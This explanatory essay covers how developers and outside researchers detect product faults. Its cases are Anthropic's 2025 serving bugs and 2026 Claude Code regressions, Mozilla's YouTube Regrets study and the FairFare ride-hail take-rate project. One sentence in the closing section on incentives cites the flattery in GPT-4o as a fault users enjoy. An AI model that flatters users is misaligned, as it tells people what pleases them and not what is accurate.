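|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers, often several in a row | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September, though the fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own platform |
| A wrong setting corrupted some text | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, share not given | 25 August to 2 September |
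| A bug sometimes discarded the most likely next word | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, share not given | 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each person sends many messages. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of encountering the fault. But follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the one before, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

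Before the full account came out, Anthropic reported on its status page that the bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (quoted in Willison, 2025). That was accurate for most of the month, but readers could not tell from it how many people had encountered the problem.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still completes the test task. Scores also varied a lot by chance, which made a small decline hard to see. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the failures people described. On 29 August, a change to how Anthropic distributed traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and complaints jumped. Staff considered the change routine and didn't connect it with the complaints.

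Repeating a user's prompt would not have been a reliable check either. At a rate of 0.8%, an engineer who tried it in 100 separate conversations would have had about a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server. If the engineer had sent all 100 in one conversation, they might all have gone to the same server, and the chance of missing the fault could have been as high as 99%. The engineer might then have concluded that the user was mistaken.

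### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026, users began complaining that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Some later said it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices, and others said they were reaching their usage limits unexpectedly fast. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes also affected two related products, but not customers who connected their own software to the models through Anthropic's API.

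| Change | Reason for it | What went wrong | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reasoned less by default ("medium" effort instead of "high") | Long reasoning made the program seem frozen | Answers seemed less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| The software deleted old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made its choices | 26 March to 10 April |
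| A new instruction told Claude to write less | The new Opus 4.7 model was wordy | The quality of its code fell | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic lowered the effort setting deliberately. Some users had complained about delays, and the company's tests showed that medium effort was much faster for most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. The tests had detected the decline, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The company writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. The models were the same, but users who suspected a deliberate change to the product were partly right.

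The deletion bug was much harder to find. It had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic believes it also made people reach their usage limits sooner, because the software could no longer reuse stored work from earlier requests.

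The instruction to write less had also passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from Claude Code's instructions to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

Anthropic began investigating in early March and took about six weeks to resolve all three problems, one of which it introduced near the end of that time. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Unlike the 2025 account, this one gives no figures for the share of requests or users affected. The reduced effort probably affected most Claude Code users, since most kept the medium setting.

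### Why the reports contradicted each other

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) notes that the problems users saw depended on when they used Claude Code and which features they relied on. The table shows what three invented users might have noticed in 2026. Ana keeps the default settings and works in short sessions. Ben chose high effort and often returns to a session after lunch. Chloe uses the same models through the API.

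| Date | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Less intelligent | Normal | Normal |
| 1 April | Less intelligent | Forgetful | Normal |
| 8 April | Normal | Forgetful | Normal |
| 12 April | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 18 April | Worse code | Worse code | Normal |

On 8 April, Ana would have been right to say that Anthropic had fixed the problem, Ben that it hadn't, and Chloe that there had never been one. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash over reports of performance* (Nolan, 2026) described the public anger on 14 April, when Anthropic had repaired two of the faults and not yet introduced the third.

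Combining everyone's complaints can hide a bug that affects only some sessions. Suppose users normally complain about 0.5% of sessions, but a bug raises this to 2% for sessions resumed after an hour. If those make up a tenth of all sessions, the overall rate rises only from 0.5% to 0.65%. The fourfold increase among the affected sessions would look like a small change in users' mood.

Staff can separate the causes more easily if the program attaches its version, settings and idle time to each report. They can then compare people who received a change with people who didn't. Users can help by mentioning what happened just before the fault. Instead of "Claude has got stupid", for example, a much more useful report would be "Claude forgot the plan when I came back from lunch".

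### Repairing the fault and telling users

Anthropic first responded to the complaints about reduced effort by adding notices and making the effort setting easier to find, without changing the default. Most users still did not change the setting, so the company restored the higher default.

Developers don't always need to prove a cause before acting. In 2025, Anthropic couldn't reproduce the word-selection bug on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there anyway because the model might have been affected. It also replaced a faster, approximate method of choosing words with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

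Repairs can introduce new faults. Anthropic's engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but this exposed a deeper bug the workaround had hidden. After they reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, users reported problems with Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and Anthropic reversed the change there too on 12 September. The later reports showed that the first repair was incomplete, so a developer should keep reading complaints after it thinks it has fixed a problem.

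Anthropic told users about the 2025 repairs on its status page. *Model output quality* (2025) shows updates on 12 September and a link to the full account on 17 September. In April 2026 the company reset usage limits for all subscribers. This was a reasonable remedy for people who had reached their limits early, but it didn't make up for hours lost to bad code. Neither account mentions replying to the people who had reported problems.

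In its 2025 account, Anthropic asked people to use Claude Code's bug-report command or the thumbs-down button, and invited researchers to email new ways of measuring quality. It also promised better tools for investigating reports without weakening privacy, more sensitive tests, and continuous tests on the systems that serve customers. In 2026 it added an X account and GitHub discussion threads to explain product decisions, and promised that more staff would use the public version and that it would introduce risky changes gradually.

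The 2025 promises did not prevent another long investigation seven months later. This does not show that they failed, because the new faults were in the software around the models rather than in the servers. Anthropic again had to rely on users. It said the repairs were made possible by people who had sent feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples.

### Mozilla's study of YouTube

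Anthropic could inspect its own code and reverse a change, but outsiders have to gather their own evidence and then persuade the company that runs the product to act. *YouTube Regrets* (2021) reports on a study of YouTube's recommendations that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran without YouTube's help.

Mozilla released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report any YouTube video they regretted watching. Mozilla didn't define "regret", because it wanted to hear about the full range of bad experiences. Each report recorded the video and how the person had reached it, and people could add a comment and the last few YouTube pages they had visited.

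Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 volunteers installed the extension, and 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports. The extension also counted the videos volunteers watched, even if they reported nothing, so Mozilla could calculate rates, which is impossible with most collections of complaints.

| Videos | Regrets per 10,000 watched |
|---|---|
| Recommended by YouTube | 13.9 |
| Found through a search | 9.6 |
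| Watched in countries where English is the main language | 11.0 |
| Watched in other countries | 17.5 |

Recommended videos accounted for 71% of the reports. That figure alone is weak evidence against the recommendations, because a YouTube executive had said that recommendations produce at least 70% of viewing time. The rates are more convincing, since volunteers regretted recommended videos about 45% more often than videos they had searched for, based on the figures in the table. Mozilla gives the difference as 40%.

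The 60% higher rate outside English-speaking countries could mean that YouTube's safeguards work less well in other languages. It could also reflect differences in who volunteered and what they chose to report, as Mozilla acknowledges.

Research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed about a third of the reports. From their judgements, Mozilla estimated that under YouTube's own rules, 12.2% of reported videos should not have been on the site or should not have been recommended. Most reports therefore concerned videos that the reviewers thought YouTube could allow and recommend. By June 2021, 189 of the recommended videos that volunteers had reported were no longer available, after a total of 160 million views.

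YouTube responded to the study in public statements, but Dai and colleagues say it never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result, so outsiders can't tell whether the study improved YouTube. They also lack basic data for a follow-up, such as how often YouTube recommends a particular video. At a US Senate hearing in April 2021, YouTube's representative wouldn't commit to publishing that figure.

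### Drivers' pay and a Colorado law

Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) worked with a Colorado union that already had a particular law in mind. Their paper, *FairFare*, describes a website that collects ride-hail drivers' records and estimates the "take rate", the share of the passenger's fare that the company keeps. The union had failed to pass a transparency bill in 2023, and some organisers blamed this partly on lobbyists, who could support their claims with companies' internal data.

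The researchers first suggested putting codes in cars that passengers could scan to enter their fares. Union members objected that a driver could lose their account if a passenger complained. Drivers instead gave FairFare access to their Uber records through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll data.

The union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 rides. Uber kept 30% of the fare on average. Drivers in a survey had guessed that it kept 55% and thought 21% would be fair; the actual average in that analysis was 33%. An opinion piece in The Colorado Sun (2023) had put Uber's share as high as 50% to 70%. The data therefore supported the drivers' complaint that Uber took more than they considered fair, but not their estimate of how much it took.

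These drivers weren't a random sample. The researchers also excluded rides on which Uber lost money, which makes the average take rate look higher.

In June 2024, Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-075. Since February 2025, it has required companies to show passengers and drivers how much the passenger paid and how much the driver received. *Building on Colorado’s Success*, written by FairFare's team and released by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls it the first state law to require this kind of transparency about fees and pay.

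Dai and colleagues credit FairFare with a direct effect on legislation, but the evidence is limited. Two union organisers told Calacci and colleagues that the data had helped them decide what to argue for, and that rides with take rates of 80% or more had supported drivers' stories. But the researchers couldn't trace any phrase in the law to their data, and they acknowledge that the organisers may have been reluctant to criticise people they wanted to keep working with. Westword attributes the law to years of campaigning by drivers. FairFare probably helped an existing campaign, but there's no way to know whether the bill would have failed without it.

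Averages were also less useful to campaigners than extreme cases. When the measured take rate was lower than drivers expected, organisers looked for other data that fitted their members' accounts. Companies can select favourable evidence too, which is a good reason to publish the full results and the method.

Uber sued over Colorado's driver pay disclosure law, arguing that it forced the company to make statements against its will. Rostain's *The untapped potential of rideshare take rate disclosure requirements* explains that a judge refused to block the law before it took effect. Uber then stopped letting passengers tip during rides and blamed the law, which required only that passengers see the fare information before they tipped. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that Uber and the state settled in November 2025 without disclosing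 the terms.

### Who has a reason to act

Anthropic had a commercial reason to repair Claude Code, because programmers notice bad code and can switch to a competitor. A developer has less reason to fix a fault that users enjoy, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, or one that mainly harms people who aren't customers. YouTube may also have had less reason to act, because the videos that Mozilla's volunteers reported had been gaining views faster than others they watched, and recommending fewer of them could have reduced viewing.

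A developer can also keep its findings private, and even when it publishes a detailed account, it decides what others learn. In one such account in 2025, Anthropic wrote that it doesn't usually share that much technical detail, and outsiders can't check its figures against the logs.

Outside projects have more freedom to publish, but Dai and colleagues see no certain way to fund them long term. FairFare grew out of an earlier project, DriversSeat, and it's unclear whether anyone used the data DriversSeat collected.

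Outside projects have weaknesses besides money. FairFare relies on Argyle, and it couldn't calculate take rates for Lyft because Argyle's Lyft data didn't include passengers' fares. An outside project can also have ties to the company it studies, and readers need to know about them. Mozilla, for example, disclosed that Google, which owns YouTube, is the default search engine in Firefox in many regions.

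### Deadlines, outside access and a duty to answer

Developers could publish how quickly they respond to reports, or a regulator could set a deadline. US financial companies mostly meet their 15-day deadline for answering complaints. But under the same deadline, Anthropic would have had to answer complaints from early August 2025 before it had opened its investigation, when an honest reply would have been that staff hadn't found a fault.

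Such a reply could still be useful if staff used it to explain what they had tried and ask the user for more detail. A developer could set one deadline for this first reply and another for reporting the result. The developer should also publish how many complaints led to a repair.

There is better evidence that outside access can reveal hidden problems. New York and Chicago require ride-hail companies to disclose data, which has exposed price discrimination, according to Calacci and colleagues. But a legal right to data isn't enough if companies can ignore it. Worker Info Exchange, a London organisation, tried to combine the records that drivers could request under European data protection law, but companies didn't comply with its requests and drivers had little legal recourse.

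The format matters too. In comments on Colorado's rules for delivery companies, Dalal asked the state to require machine-readable files as well as PDFs. Researchers could learn a lot about chatbots without seeing private conversations. If Anthropic had published the date of every change to Claude Code, along with daily complaint counts for each version and setting, outsiders could have checked whether complaints rose after a particular change.

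A duty to answer individual reports would not have been enough to tell apart the faults in Claude, because staff could have replied to Ana, Ben and Chloe without comparing their accounts. The US vaccine system, whose officials look for patterns across reports, is a better model. An AI developer could similarly commit to investigating when complaints about one version pass a preset level, and to publishing the result even if it finds no fault.
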